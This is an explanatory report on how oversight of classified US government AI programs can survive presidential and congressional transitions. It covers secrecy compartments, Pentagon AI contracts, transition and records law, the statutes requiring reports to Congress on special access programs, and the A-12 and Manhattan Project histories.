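# Keeping oversight continuous for classified AI programs when governments change

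## Secret AI programs and what a change of government does to their oversight

Officials may disclose the content of a classified government program, and sometimes its existence, only to people with a security clearance and a need to know. Oversight means that people outside the program who are allowed to know about it check whether it is lawful, safe and worth its cost. In the United States, the overseers are senior executive branch officials, a handful of congressional committees, and inspectors general, who audit and investigate an agency from inside and report to both its head and Congress. Courts and journalists, who check most other government activity, usually learn about secret programs late and only in part.

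Advanced AI is now part of this secret work. The people who oversee it serve limited terms, and an election can remove many of them within months, while the software, contracts and engineers stay in place. Their replacements have no press coverage or public debate to learn from, so they rely on what others tell them.

### Clearances, compartments and being read in

US rules classify information by the harm its release could do. Officials mark it Confidential if release could damage national security, Secret if the damage could be serious, and Top Secret if it could be exceptionally grave. A clearance makes a person eligible to see material up to a given level. To see a particular document, the person must also have a need to know, and the office that controls the document decides whether they do.

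Access to the most sensitive work requires both a clearance and admission to a compartment, a closed list of people allowed to know about one secret activity. To add someone, the program's officials "read in" that person by explaining the activity and having them sign an agreement not to discuss it with anyone off the list. In the Pentagon, a compartment is usually a special access program, which has stricter access limits than its classification level alone would require. The intelligence agencies' counterpart is the controlled access program. An officer with a Top Secret clearance who has not been read in to one of these programs may not even know its name.

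Presidents and members of Congress need no clearance because their office makes them eligible, but being eligible doesn't mean they know what to ask for. Knowledge of a compartment passes from person to person, so whenever someone who knows about it leaves, fewer people can pass it on.

### Developing, testing and using AI in secret

A government can secretly develop AI models, test them, and use them in daily work. Development means training a new model or training an existing one further on the government's own data. Testing is meant to show what a model can do and how it fails. Each activity leaves different traces for a new administration to find. Use involves many staff and several suppliers, so the new administration will probably come across it. Testing produces reports, which can be locked away unread. Development produces model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone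 with a copy of the weights can run the model, so an agency could officially close a development program and still keep a working model.

Use is the best documented of the three. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported that in February 2026 the only frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) available on the military's classified systems was Claude, which Anthropic supplied through the data-analysis contractor Palantir. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon insisted on being able to use the model for "all lawful purposes". Negotiations broke down, and the department labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which the company challenged in court.

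On May 1, 2026, the War Department, the administration's new name for the Defense Department, announced replacements for Anthropic's models. Its press release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, lists eight companies that agreed to put their AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use": SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI on its classified* (2026) explains that the agreements cover Impact Level 6 networks, which handle data up to Secret, and Impact Level 7, a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems. Some of the companies already had contracts, while others were still settling details. The department gave neither a start date nor a price, and Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI on classified* (2026) reports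 that it was unclear how the military would use the tools. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reports that, according to the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, about 90 percent of the classified work had moved off Anthropic's models by September 10. The public therefore knows which companies and networks are involved, but little about what the AI is used for.

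Testing is harder for outsiders to see. A Freedom of Information Act lawsuit produced more than 400 pages of the Pentagon's AI contracts, and one version of OpenAI's contract requires the company to deliver "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models". It defines these as models for national security uses with "minimal refusal rates", meaning that they would seldom turn down a request. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that a government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation. OpenAI said that it had rejected the wording and that the final text left it out. The contract of February 27, 2026, which extended the work to classified networks, has the same heading, but the government blacked out everything beneath it. Whichever account of the earlier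 document is right, the released pages don't show what these models are tested for.

The heading also shows how testing merges into development, because "refinement" means changing the model. Some development began publicly. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million (CDAO, 2025). The companies were to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting", and those prototypes became the basis of the tools now on classified networks, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). Later amendments added deliverables that the government redacted. OpenAI's February contract also provides for company engineers to work inside military units. It has a section titled "System Oversight", but only the title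 is public. The documents released so far for Google and xAI contain no such section.

In March 2026 The Decoder described Pentagon plans to let companies train models on classified material such as surveillance reports, inside accredited data centers, after a first trial with unclassified data. Until then, models could process classified data but not be trained on it. The Pentagon would own the data, and company staff would need clearances to see any of it. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military* cites *MIT Technology Review* and also describes this as a plan, and the evidence supports no more than that. No public evidence establishes that the US government has secretly trained a frontier model of its own. It might have, and an incoming administration would find that kind of program the hardest to discover without help.

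### Who leaves and who may stay

When the presidency changes hands, the president and vice president leave at noon on January 20, along with nearly all the political appointees who run the departments and most senior White House staff. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Transitions* cites an estimate of the posts a president and his staff had to fill in 2008, including 1,756 that need Senate confirmation, 2,530 presidential appointments that do not, 944 on the White House staff and 2,224 lower-level political posts in the agencies. Many staff of the National Security Council, which coordinates defense and intelligence for the president, are career officials on loan who return to their agencies and take what they know with them.

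New presidents are slow to replace top national security officials. In *Presidential Transitions are a Perilous Moment for National Security*, Blachman, Brophy and colleagues (2023) counted more than 30 top positions and found that none of the last four presidents had filled or named people for more than 55 percent of them by their thirtieth day in office. Turnover is also high after reelection. Under the last three presidents to win a second term, an average of 46 percent of top officials resigned in the first six months of that term.

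Career officials normally stay when the administration changes, and they are the main source of knowledge about a secret program's past. They can help a new administration only if some of them are on the program's access list and someone with authority asks them about it. Inspectors general have no fixed term and by custom also stay on, but the custom is weak. In January 2025, four days into his second term, President Trump dismissed about seventeen of them, including the Pentagon's.

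Contractors can stay on a classified AI program after the officials overseeing it leave. The 2025 prototype agreements run for two years regardless of election results, and company engineers may understand a classified model better than any official does. But their duties are to the agency that signed the contract, not to an incoming president's advisers. Contractors can also leave a program quickly, even without a change of government. Anthropic was removed from most classified work within months, in the middle of a presidential term. Rules can change quickly too, since a new president can rewrite a presidential directive, such as the 2026 memorandum on national security AI, on the first day in office.

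### What the outgoing side must tell the incoming side

A new president can know about a secret program without being able to judge it, as John F. Kennedy found in 1961. In March 1960, President Eisenhower had approved a CIA plan to land Cuban exiles and overthrow Fidel Castro. The day before the inauguration, he urged Kennedy to do whatever was necessary to change Cuba's government. Kennedy had received briefings by then, though accounts differ on how much of the plan they covered. Once in office, he abolished two Eisenhower committees, the Planning Board and the Operations Coordinating Board, which had reviewed policies and tracked how agencies carried them out. His new advisers did not know the agencies well enough to do this work themselves. On April 16 he called off a second air strike, and the landing at the Bay of Pigs collapsed. Cuban forces captured about 1,200 exiles and killed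 more than 100. Blachman and colleagues treat the affair as a lesson in getting information and trusting it. It also shows why it matters who judges a program, because the officers who had planned the operation still knew the most about it.

No law governed handovers until the Presidential Transition Act of 1963, which provided federal money, offices and services for the incoming team. These become available when the General Services Administration, the agency that manages federal buildings, formally recognizes who has won. Congress has amended the law several times, and the most important changes for secret programs came after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The disputed election of 2000 had cut 36 days from George W. Bush's transition, and the commission that investigated the attacks concluded that the delay had slowed the appointment of key officials. A 2004 intelligence reform law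 adopted many of the commission's proposals.

Since 2004, the outgoing administration has had to give the president-elect a classified summary of operational threats to the country's security, "major military or covert operations", and any decisions still pending about the use of force. That summary could omit a powerful model that an agency has spent two years secretly training. The model is the government's own asset, so it would not be an operational threat unless someone had stolen the weights or the model had caused a serious incident. Training it is not a military operation in the ordinary sense, nor a covert one, which in US law refers to hidden efforts to influence events abroad. A pending decision on the use of force would require mentioning the model only if the decision depended on it. A raid planned with the model's help would belong in the summary, but the summary could describe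 the raid without mentioning the model.

An outgoing official could mention the program, since the list is a minimum. A broad reading of "major military operations" might also cover a very large development effort. But an official who preferred not to mention the program could rely on the plainer reading of the text. Under the 2004 amendment, a new president learns about imminent dangers and actions already under way, and a development program is usually neither.

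The best handover on record, from George W. Bush to Barack Obama, went well beyond what the law required. In 2008 Bush's staff wrote 40 national security memos for Obama's team and arranged clearances for some of its members before the election. On January 13, 2009, a week before the inauguration, the two teams practiced responding to a terrorist attack together. These steps depended on goodwill, and the next decade and a half showed that either side can delay the process.

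In 2020 the outgoing administration caused the delay. Americans voted on November 3, and news organizations declared Joe Biden the winner on November 7. The General Services Administration, under Trump, did not recognize the result until November 23.

In 2024 the delay came from the incoming side. Axios' *Trump blows through transition deadlines, sparking security concerns* reports that Trump's team missed the legal deadlines of September 1 for an agreement on offices and computer systems and October 1 for one with the White House. The White House agreement mattered more, because without it the team had no access to any agency's staff or documents. Signing would have meant a $5,000 cap on donations to the transition, disclosure of donors and an ethics pledge. The team signed the White House agreement on November 26, three weeks after the election, and one with the Justice Department on security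 checks on December 3, but it never signed the agreement on offices.

Each of these delays used up about three of the eleven weeks between election and inauguration. The loss is worse than it sounds for a compartment, because newcomers need clearances before anyone can read them in, and the officials best placed to do that are often about to leave.

### Where the records go

Written records can make up for the loss of departing officials if their successors can find them. The Federal Records Act of 1950 covers agency records, which stay with the agency when its head leaves. The Presidential Records Act of 1978 covers the records of the president and White House staff, which belong to the United States and go to the National Archives at the end of the term. The public must wait at least five years to see these presidential records, and up to twelve for some categories. A sitting president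 can see a predecessor's records sooner if official business requires it, although the former president may claim privilege, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Authority to Regulate Presidential Recordkeeping* (2026).

The records of a secret AI program would therefore be split between two places. Contracts, test results and technical files would remain at the Pentagon or an intelligence agency, still inside their compartment. Records of the White House discussions that explain why a president approved the program, and on what conditions, would move to the Archives. A new president can ask for them, but would first have to know that they exist. Congress also wrote both laws with documents in mind. Whether the weights of a model on a company's servers count as an agency's record may depend on the contract, and the public has seen these contracts only in redacted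 form.

The law on White House records is now in dispute. On April 1, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions the executive branch by custom treats as binding, declared the Presidential Records Act unconstitutional and concluded that the president need not obey it. The office argued that Congress has no power over a president's papers, which were each president's property before the 1970s. The Congressional Research Service points to two weaknesses in that argument: the Supreme Court upheld a similar law for Richard Nixon's records in 1977, and the office's opinion did not discuss the clause of the Constitution that lets Congress make rules for property of the United States.

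On May 20, Judge John Bates ruled that the White House must keep following the Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Officials Must Comply with Presidential Records Act* (2026). His order names the National Security Council, according to American Oversight, a watchdog group that brought the case with the American Historical Association. The administration appealed. In October, judges of the federal appeals court in Washington pressed its lawyer to say where a president's control over his papers would end, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim*. Johnson's *Do Americans own the president's papers?* (2026) notes that the dispute could reach the Supreme Court. If the administration won, a future president who wanted to know what the White House had decided about a secret AI program might have to ask a predecessor, possibly a political enemy, for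 access to records that the predecessor privately owned.

### Congress changes on its own calendar

A new Congress convenes in January 2027, after the November 2026 midterm elections and two years before the next presidential inauguration on January 20, 2029. Some of the few legislators who know about secret programs will leave, while the officials who run those programs will stay.

Every seat in the House of Representatives was on the ballot in 2026, and the House appoints new committees at the start of each Congress, including those for intelligence, the armed services and appropriations. About two thirds of senators did not face election that year, so more of the Senate's knowledge carries over, but its committee posts also change with retirements, defeats and changes of majority. The smallest group told about secret programs is the Gang of Eight, which consists of the party leaders of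 the House and Senate and the chairs and ranking members (the senior members from the minority party) of the two intelligence committees. A new holder of one of these offices does not automatically know what the last one was told. When a chamber changes hands, its leaders and chairs change roles or are replaced, and committee staff, whom the chairs and ranking members hire, may leave with them.

The Presidential Transition Act does not apply to a change of chair on a congressional committee. A departing chair may not describe a compartment to a successor until the executive branch has read the successor in. The successor has to rely on the committee's locked files, any remaining cleared staff, and the laws that require agencies to report to Congress.

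## What US law makes agencies tell Congress about special access programs

Six statutes set out what agencies must tell Congress about their most secret programs. Congress passed the oldest in 1987 and the two newest in 2022, each for a different part of the government. What Congress learns about a program therefore depends on which agency runs it and how tightly that agency restricts access. None of the six mentions AI or requires fuller reports when a program is unusually powerful or dangerous.

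### The Pentagon's yearly reports

According to the House Armed Services Committee, spending on "black" programs, a loose name for the Pentagon's most secret work, rose eightfold between 1981 and 1986. Maroni (1989), in *Special Access Programs and the Defense Budget*, writes that this worried Congress, where some members suspected officials of using special access to escape purchasing rules or hide mismanagement. A commission that reviewed Pentagon security in 1985 had thought such misuse possible but documented no real evidence of it.

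In 1987, the Defense Investigative Service, which inspected contractors' security, reviewed 101 special access programs at 607 contractor sites. According to the House committee, the inspectors found a "significant number" of programs that were either illegitimate or unknown to the people supposed to police them. A quarter of the contractors' special access operations had never been inspected. A Pentagon official called the finding about illegitimate and unknown programs "completely wrong", but the defense secretary accepted 40 of the 42 changes that a review panel proposed in response to the study.

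Congress passed a reporting law in the defense authorization act of December 4, 1987, although the Pentagon held that it needed no new law. The provision used amendments by Representative Barbara Boxer and Senator Lowell Weicker and is now section 119 of title 10 of the U.S. Code. By March 1 each year, the secretary of defense must send the defense committees a report on every special access program in the president's budget. The report must include a brief description of each program, its major milestones, its cost in every past year, and estimated costs for the current year, the budget year and the four years after that. A separate report on new programs is due by February 1. It must justify the special access designation, estimate each program's total cost, and identify existing programs with a similar technology or mission.

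The Pentagon must also notify the committees and then wait 30 days before starting a special access program. The committees can use that time to ask questions or threaten the program's budget, but they cannot veto it. Officials must normally give the committees 14 days' notice before changing a program's classification or making classified facts about it public.

Most of the required information is about money and schedule. For a program that trains an AI model, the secretary could meet every requirement by giving its purpose, cost and milestones, without saying what the model can do or how it behaved in tests.

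Ordinary members of the defense committees can see most of this material. Members of other committees need the Pentagon's agreement, which it gives after consulting a defense committee's chair and ranking member, according to a 2012 Air Force instruction quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that follows government secrecy. Few aides can help members with this material. The Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026) notes that a House member may have no more than two cleared aides in a personal office, and that neither may have access to compartmented intelligence. Committee staff know more, but in 1989 Maroni found that no single committee aide had access to every special access program. The Pentagon replied that Congress collectively knew of all of them, but that could stop being true if a single aide left.

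### The waiver and the people it leaves informed

The defense secretary can leave information out of these reports if the secretary determines that including it would harm national security. Each waiver requires a separate decision, and the secretary must give the omitted information and the reason for the waiver to the chair and ranking member of each defense committee. A program handled this way is called a waived special access program.

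Either twelve or eight legislators still learn of a waived Pentagon program, depending on whether one follows the law's text or the usual practice. Section 119 defines the defense committees as six bodies, which are the Armed Services Committee, the Appropriations Committee, and the Appropriations subcommittee on defense in each chamber. Each has a chair and a ranking member, which makes twelve posts, though one person may hold two of them. The Federation of American Scientists puts the number at eight. That fits Maroni's description of the Pentagon as usually dealing with only the two Armed Services committees and the two defense subcommittees. These eight people are a different group from the Gang of Eight, which includes the Speaker of the House, who might never hear of a waived program.

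The U.S. Air Force (2017) policy directive also gives the committees' staff directors access to waived programs, and it gives the heads of the intelligence committees access to those within their oversight role. Anyone else needs approval from the secretary or deputy secretary of defense.

The waiver applies to the reports, but the Pentagon must still notify the committees and wait 30 days before it starts a waived program. Section 119 doesn't specify how much information the notice must contain, or whether notifying a committee's two leaders counts as notifying the committee.

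A 2010 directive required Department of Defense officials to keep custody of everything they submitted to Congress about waived programs, and nobody, including legislators, could store a copy elsewhere without approval from the secretary or deputy secretary. The directive that replaced it, the Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024), assigns a central office to keep records of what the department has told Congress and a single authoritative record of who has access to its special access programs. A new committee chair or defense secretary could learn a great deal from these records. But the requirement to keep them comes from an internal directive, which a deputy secretary signed and a later one can change without asking Congress.

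### Other departments and the White House

The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear warheads, has its own version of the Pentagon rule in 50 U.S.C. § 2426. Congress created the agency in 1999, amid alarm over suspected Chinese espionage at the weapons laboratories. The Energy Department already had to submit similar reports on its nuclear weapons work. Both of the agency's yearly reports are due by February 1. Its administrator can also waive the 30-day wait, which the defense secretary cannot do. An administrator who does so must inform the chair and ranking member of each congressional defense committee, but the law sets no deadline, so a program could begin before anyone in Congress had heard of it.

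In November 1993 Congress extended the yearly reporting requirement and the 30-day wait to all other departments that run special access programs, except the intelligence agencies. The reports went to "Congress" until a 2018 amendment named the recipients: the congressional leadership, the committees that authorize and fund the department, and each chamber's main committee for government oversight. Under section 3348 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, a department head who uses a waiver to leave something out of the report must still give it to the same leaders and committees.

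That left programs that no department had formally set up, including any that a president ran directly. Congress covered them on March 15, 2022, in section 3348a of the U.S. Code, *Congressional oversight of sensitive programs not covered by other provisions of law*. Congress didn't explain in the section what prompted it, but the definition suggests a concern about programs run by a president, since it covers any similar sensitive program in the government, "including one established at the direction of the President". Only the Speaker, the House minority leader, and the Senate majority and minority leaders receive the reports, but the section has no waiver. The 30-day wait applies, and nobody may spend money on the program until the head of the office running it has briefed those four leaders.

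### Intelligence agencies and covert action

Intelligence agencies have a broader reporting duty, which Congress enacted in 1980 and rewrote in 1991. Under the U.S. Code's *General congressional oversight provisions*, the president must keep the two intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant ones that have not yet begun. The law doesn't require the committees' approval. Congress created the committees in 1976 and 1977 after press reports of CIA abuses, and the "fully and currently informed" wording goes back to the 1946 law that set up its atomic energy committee.

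The National Security Act leaves room for dispute over how much detail agencies can withhold from the committees. Its general provisions say that nothing in the Act authorizes officials to withhold information from the committees because it is classified or would reveal sources and methods. But the sections on agencies' own reports require agencies to inform the committees only as far as "due regard" for protecting such secrets allows.

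The act of March 15, 2022, also created a separate rule for controlled access programs, section 3091a of the U.S. Code (*Congressional oversight of controlled access programs*). Before an agency creates such a program, or any compartment or subcompartment within one, it must notify the two intelligence committees, the two Appropriations committees and the four party leaders, but it does not have to wait after giving notice. The director of national intelligence must brief the same committees and leaders on every program at least twice a year, and whenever one of them asks.

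Each agency must also send them a yearly list of all its active compartments and of those it closed during the year. For a new committee chair, this list may be the most useful document the six laws require, because it covers finished work. An agency that trained a model and then closed the compartment would have to list the closure, even if it kept the weights.

Congress tightened the rule in December 2024. An agency may not spend money on a new program or compartment until it has notified Congress. It must also notify Congress before moving a capability out of a controlled access program, for instance into a Pentagon special access program, unless an urgent counterintelligence problem or a reorganization requires the move. Section 3091a contains no waiver provision.

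Covert action reporting has a separate history. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence* traces the first reporting law to 1974, after the CIA had failed to inform Congress of its activities in Chile and Southeast Asia. Observers described the early notices as oral and often cursory (Congressional Research Service, 2019). On January 17, 1986, President Reagan signed a secret order to send missiles to Iran. Several months later, the CIA's director agreed with the Senate committee to give advance notice when an operation first supplied significant military equipment (Congressional Research Service, 2006). The committees learned of the Iran order from the press that November.

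The affair led Congress to write the present rule, section 3093 of title 50, in August 1991. The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* requires the president to sign a written finding that a covert action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. In an emergency, the president can put the finding in writing within 48 hours of the decision, but a finding cannot approve an action that has already happened. The president must report the finding to both intelligence committees before the action begins. If "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests" demand it, the president may tell only the Gang of Eight. A president who gives no advance notice must inform the committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay.

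A 2010 amendment made it harder to restrict a finding to the Gang of Eight indefinitely. Within 180 days, the president must either give all committee members access or give the Gang of Eight new written reasons for the limit. Meanwhile, the other members must receive notice of the finding and a general description of it. The president must also record which legislators received the finding and when. None of the other five laws requires such a record, which would be valuable to a new administration. But because the president keeps the record, it may leave the White House with the other presidential papers at the end of the term.

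### One AI program in four places

Suppose that in 2027 the government starts a secret program to train a powerful AI model on classified data, limits access to a short list of people, and is still running the program when a new president takes office on January 20, 2029. The table shows who in Congress would learn of it. The Energy Department has two rows because a separate law covers its nuclear weapons agency.

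| Where the program sits | Who in Congress learns of it | Before it starts | After it starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | Armed Services and Appropriations committees; eight to twelve of their leaders if waived | Notice, then 30 days | Reports by February 1 (new programs) and March 1 (all programs) |
| Intelligence agency | Intelligence and Appropriations committees, four party leaders | Notice, with no spending until then | Briefings twice a year, yearly list of compartments |
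| Energy Department, nuclear weapons agency | Congressional defense committees; only their chairs and ranking members if waived | Notice, then 30 days, unless waived | Reports by February 1 |
| Energy Department, elsewhere | Congressional leadership, the department's own committees, two government-oversight committees | Notice, then 30 days | Reports by February 1 |
| White House | Four party leaders | Notice, then 30 days, with no spending until a briefing | Report by February 1 |

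The Pentagon could avoid the advance notice by putting the training in an existing special access program. Section 119 requires notice of a new program but doesn't mention the compartments and projects into which the Pentagon divides its larger programs. The cost would still appear in the March report, though perhaps only as an increase in the existing program's budget. An intelligence agency would find this harder, because it must give notice of every new subcompartment.

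The two Energy Department rows differ greatly. If the program sat outside the nuclear weapons agency, more of Congress would hear about it than in any other placement, and a waiver would change little. If it sat inside, that agency's administrator could start the program and tell a handful of legislators afterward.

White House special access programs are reported to the fewest people, under the strictest conditions. A president would probably need an agency's computers and engineers to train a model, and an agency that ran its part as a special access program would have to report it under the law that covers that agency. If the White House trained the model without an agency, no committee would hear of the program. The four leaders would have to judge it themselves, because the section does not provide for briefing staff who understand the technology.

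If the government later used the model in a covert action, the president could limit access to the finding on that action to the Gang of Eight, no matter which agency built the model.

All these duties would bind the next administration because they fall on the office, not the person who holds it. A new defense secretary would owe the March report 40 days after the inauguration, and agencies with a February 1 deadline would have only 12 days. Preparing these reports could make new officials look at inherited programs early. However, the March report depends on the president's budget, and new presidents usually send their first full budget later in the spring. The notice for a new program is due only once, so a new secretary would not have to justify the program again. Section 119 also sets no expiry date for a predecessor's waiver.

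A larger gap is that officials owe these reports only to Congress. None of the six laws requires an outgoing defense secretary to tell the incoming one about the model, or anyone to tell a president-elect. The special access laws also wouldn't apply if an agency trained the model as an ordinary Top Secret project, without special access controls. An intelligence agency would still have a general duty to keep its committees in Congress informed, and bills introduced in 2026 would require reports specifically on those agencies' AI.

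### The A-12, a secret program that Congress knew about

The Navy's A-12, a stealth attack aircraft designed for carriers, was a special access program from its start in 1984. Congress was better placed to oversee it than almost any other secret program. The act that created section 119 also required the Pentagon to send Congress cost reports on the aircraft, under its other name, the Advanced Tactical Aircraft. Maroni notes that by 1989 any member of Congress could ask to see the program's data.

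On January 13, 1988, the Navy awarded the development contract to McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991) gives a target price of $4.379 billion and a ceiling of $4.777 billion, above which the companies would pay any costs themselves. The first flight was due in June 1990. A year into the contract, in January 1989, George H. W. Bush succeeded Reagan as president, and Dick Cheney became defense secretary that March. The Navy's program manager, Captain Lawrence Elberfeld, who had held his post since 1986, stayed on.

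People inside the program already had reason to worry. In March and July 1989 a Navy cost analyst gave Elberfeld estimates as much as $200 million above the ceiling, and Elberfeld reported a lower figure to his superiors, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the A-12 Went Down* (1991). That October the Pentagon comptroller's staff projected a $500 million overrun and a year's delay in a paper, which they withdrew after the Navy secretary and John Betti, the Pentagon's acquisition chief, disagreed.

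The Pentagon had an office that routinely checked large contracts for this kind of trouble, but Abba (2026), its senior analyst at the time, writes in *The A-12 Cost Overrun* that secrecy kept the office from seeing the program's figures. The office gained access only because the collapse of communist governments in Eastern Europe led Cheney, in December 1989, to order a review of four aircraft programs that the Pentagon might no longer need. Betti's deputy, Donald Yockey, wanted to know each program's cost and schedule status, and on March 26, 1990, the A-12 program gave one of the office's analysts access. Within a day or two, the head of the office, Gary Christle, had compared the contractors' monthly reports with the records of earlier aircraft and concluded that the contract would exceed its ceiling by at least $1 billion.

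The warning reached Cheney in a weak form. Officials mentioned an overrun of a few hundred million dollars at a briefing on March 28 and one of $1 billion on April 5. Betti did not press the point because he regarded Christle as a "new kid on the block" on this aircraft. Instead, he telephoned the companies. General Dynamics thought costs might exceed the ceiling by $100 million to $300 million, which it said the companies could absorb, and McDonnell Douglas expected no overrun.

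According to GAO, Congress's audit office, Cheney told Congress on April 26 that the A-12 would fly by early 1991 and that the contractors would complete development within the ceiling. Eight days later the contractors privately told Elberfeld that they would very probably exceed it. Elberfeld's superior, Rear Admiral John Calvert, decided not to tell the Navy's acquisition chief, and on May 31 the Navy ordered six aircraft for $1.198 billion. On June 1 the contractors formally notified the Navy that the first flight would be delayed, that they could not absorb the overrun, and that the aircraft would not meet some of its specifications.

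Chester Paul Beach, a Navy lawyer, led the Navy's inquiry, which reported that November. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General's summary, Beach concluded that the existing controls would have exposed the problems if officials had operated them properly. Abba adds that the contractors' cost systems were excellent and that analysts had read the trends correctly, but managers had not relied on their reports. The inquiry also recommended that the Pentagon fix any gaps in oversight that security rules had caused. Christle, whom secrecy had kept out, served on the inquiry team and drafted its recommendations on cost control.

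Others reached similar views independently. The magazine's account lists excessive secrecy as one of four causes that investigators and officials named. It says the program excluded staff who worked for Cheney and the Navy secretary, dropped standard reports, and passed on information by word of mouth. The inspector general described a visit to the General Dynamics plant in January 1990, when government cost analysts had to give the company their notes for a security check. The company lost one set, then decided that it had contained nothing classified. The inspector general objected to any procedure that gave a contractor control over its overseers' work, and recommended that Cheney address oversight of special access programs generally.

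Secrecy probably delayed the Pentagon's discovery of the overrun by a year or more, because Christle's office found it quickly once it had access. Secrecy can't explain why officials with full access then set the estimate aside for two months. The two investigations disagreed about who was to blame for that. Beach's Navy team considered Betti's conduct appropriate, while the inspector general faulted him for accepting general assurances without making the Navy or the companies show where Christle had gone wrong. Abba, who worked for Christle and admired Betti, agrees with Beach's team. Betti resigned in December 1990.

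Cheney refused to bail out the contractors, and the Navy cancelled the contract on January 7, 1991. By then the government had spent almost $2.7 billion on the contract, according to GAO's *Naval Aviation* (1991), and no A-12 had flown.

More reports under section 119 would have made little difference, because the secretary sends Congress the department's own estimates, and in the spring of 1990 those estimates were wrong. Members of Congress had access to the program but no independent analyst inside it. Independent checking would be harder for a secret AI program. Christle could test the contractors' figures against earlier aircraft, but an analyst newly given access to a classified model would have few similar programs to compare it with, and section 119 does not require the Pentagon to collect test results.

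### Who controls the secrets

Presidents have also questioned whether Congress can require these reports in every case. They rely mainly on *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, a 1988 Supreme Court decision. Thomas Egan lost his job at a Navy submarine base because the Navy denied him a security clearance, and he asked a federal personnel board to review the denial. The Court held 5–3 that the board had no power to do so. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that the president's authority to control access to national security information comes from the Constitution, chiefly from the role of commander in chief, and exists without any grant from Congress.

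If that authority also prevails against Congress, complying with the reporting laws is partly voluntary. President George W. Bush came close to saying so when he signed the defense spending act for fiscal 2002. He wrote that he could usually give Congress advance notice of new special access programs as a matter of comity, but that in wartime he might need to act without it.

The case supports a narrower reading. It concerned one employee's clearance and the powers of a personnel board, and Congress was not a party. Blackmun also wrote that courts hesitate to intrude on the executive in such matters "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise", and Congress has done so in the reporting laws. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether a president may ignore those laws, so in practice Congress and the executive negotiate.

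Congress's strongest tool in that bargaining is its control of spending, because the Constitution forbids the government to spend money that Congress has not appropriated. The intelligence committees were slow to use this power. On September 6, 2007, Israel bombed a facility in Syria, and most members of the committees could not find out what US intelligence knew about it. That November, former representative Lee Hamilton told the Senate committee that withholding money was its only tool against agencies that would not share information.

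Weeks later, House and Senate negotiators put such a condition into the intelligence authorization bill for fiscal 2008. Section 328, which Representative Pete Hoekstra had proposed, barred spending certain funds on an unnamed classified program until every member of both intelligence committees had been briefed on the Syrian site. The newsletter Secrecy News quoted a former committee aide who could not remember the intelligence committees doing this before, although other committees had often made funding conditional on reports.

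The condition never took effect because Bush vetoed the bill in March 2008 over its restrictions on the CIA's interrogation methods. Officials briefed the committees on the Syrian site that April, but there is no evidence that section 328 was the reason.

Congress later made such spending bars permanent for some programs. The bars in the 2022 law on presidential programs and the 2024 amendment on controlled access programs apply automatically, even if nobody in Congress knows about the program. Section 119 has no such bar, so if the Pentagon failed to report a secret AI program, Congress could cut off the program's money only after someone told a member that it existed.

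## The Manhattan Project and Truman's succession, 1942 to 1946

Congress had no reporting laws for secret programs in 1942, when the US Army took charge of building an atomic bomb. The effort became known as the Manhattan Project, after the Army engineers' district that ran it. General Leslie Groves directed it and reported to Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. The project had spent about $2.2 billion by the end of the war, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, a reprint of an Energy Department history. President Franklin Roosevelt died on April 12, 1945, less than four months before the first bomb fell on Japan. Harry Truman, who succeeded him, knew almost nothing about the project.

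### How officials hid the money

The National Defense Research Committee oversaw early government research on the bomb. Roosevelt first paid for the committee out of emergency funds, according to the University of Washington's *Big Science*. The Army later drew on the Corps of Engineers' budget and on an account called "Expediting Production". In an interview published by the oral history archive Voices of the Manhattan Project, Groves explained that officials might raise a $50 million item in an appropriations bill to $55 million and agree in advance that the extra $5 million would go to the bomb.

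By 1944 the project needed far more money than officials could divert this way, and they feared that Germany was ahead. On February 18, Stimson, Army chief of staff General George Marshall and Vannevar Bush, who led the government's wartime research, met with House Speaker Sam Rayburn, majority leader John McCormack and minority leader Joseph Martin and told them what the money was for. In June, Stimson and Bush briefed four senators: Alben Barkley, Wallace White, Styles Bridges and Elmer Thomas.

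The legislators had little basis for judging what they heard. Catie Edmondson, a *New York Times* reporter who reconstructed the meetings, says in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* that Rayburn had never heard of Bush and that Thomas had never heard the word "fission". One senator was invited by telephone an hour beforehand and instructed not to tell even his staff where he was going. Marshall's reputation seems to have persuaded the legislators more than any technical argument. The leaders agreed to put $800 million into a military spending bill under "expediting production" and to discourage discussion of it. Edmondson read the floor debates in both chambers and found that nobody had questioned the item.

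Accounts differ on how many legislators knew. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* (2004) quotes a 1961 study by Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal that describes the chairmen of the Appropriations and Military Affairs committees in both chambers as an informal joint committee on the bomb. A document from the time casts doubt on this. In February 1945 the under secretary of war, Robert Patterson, advised Stimson to consult the Speaker and the leaders he had already spoken to, "and also" the Appropriations chairmen. This wording suggests that Stimson had not yet briefed those chairmen himself.

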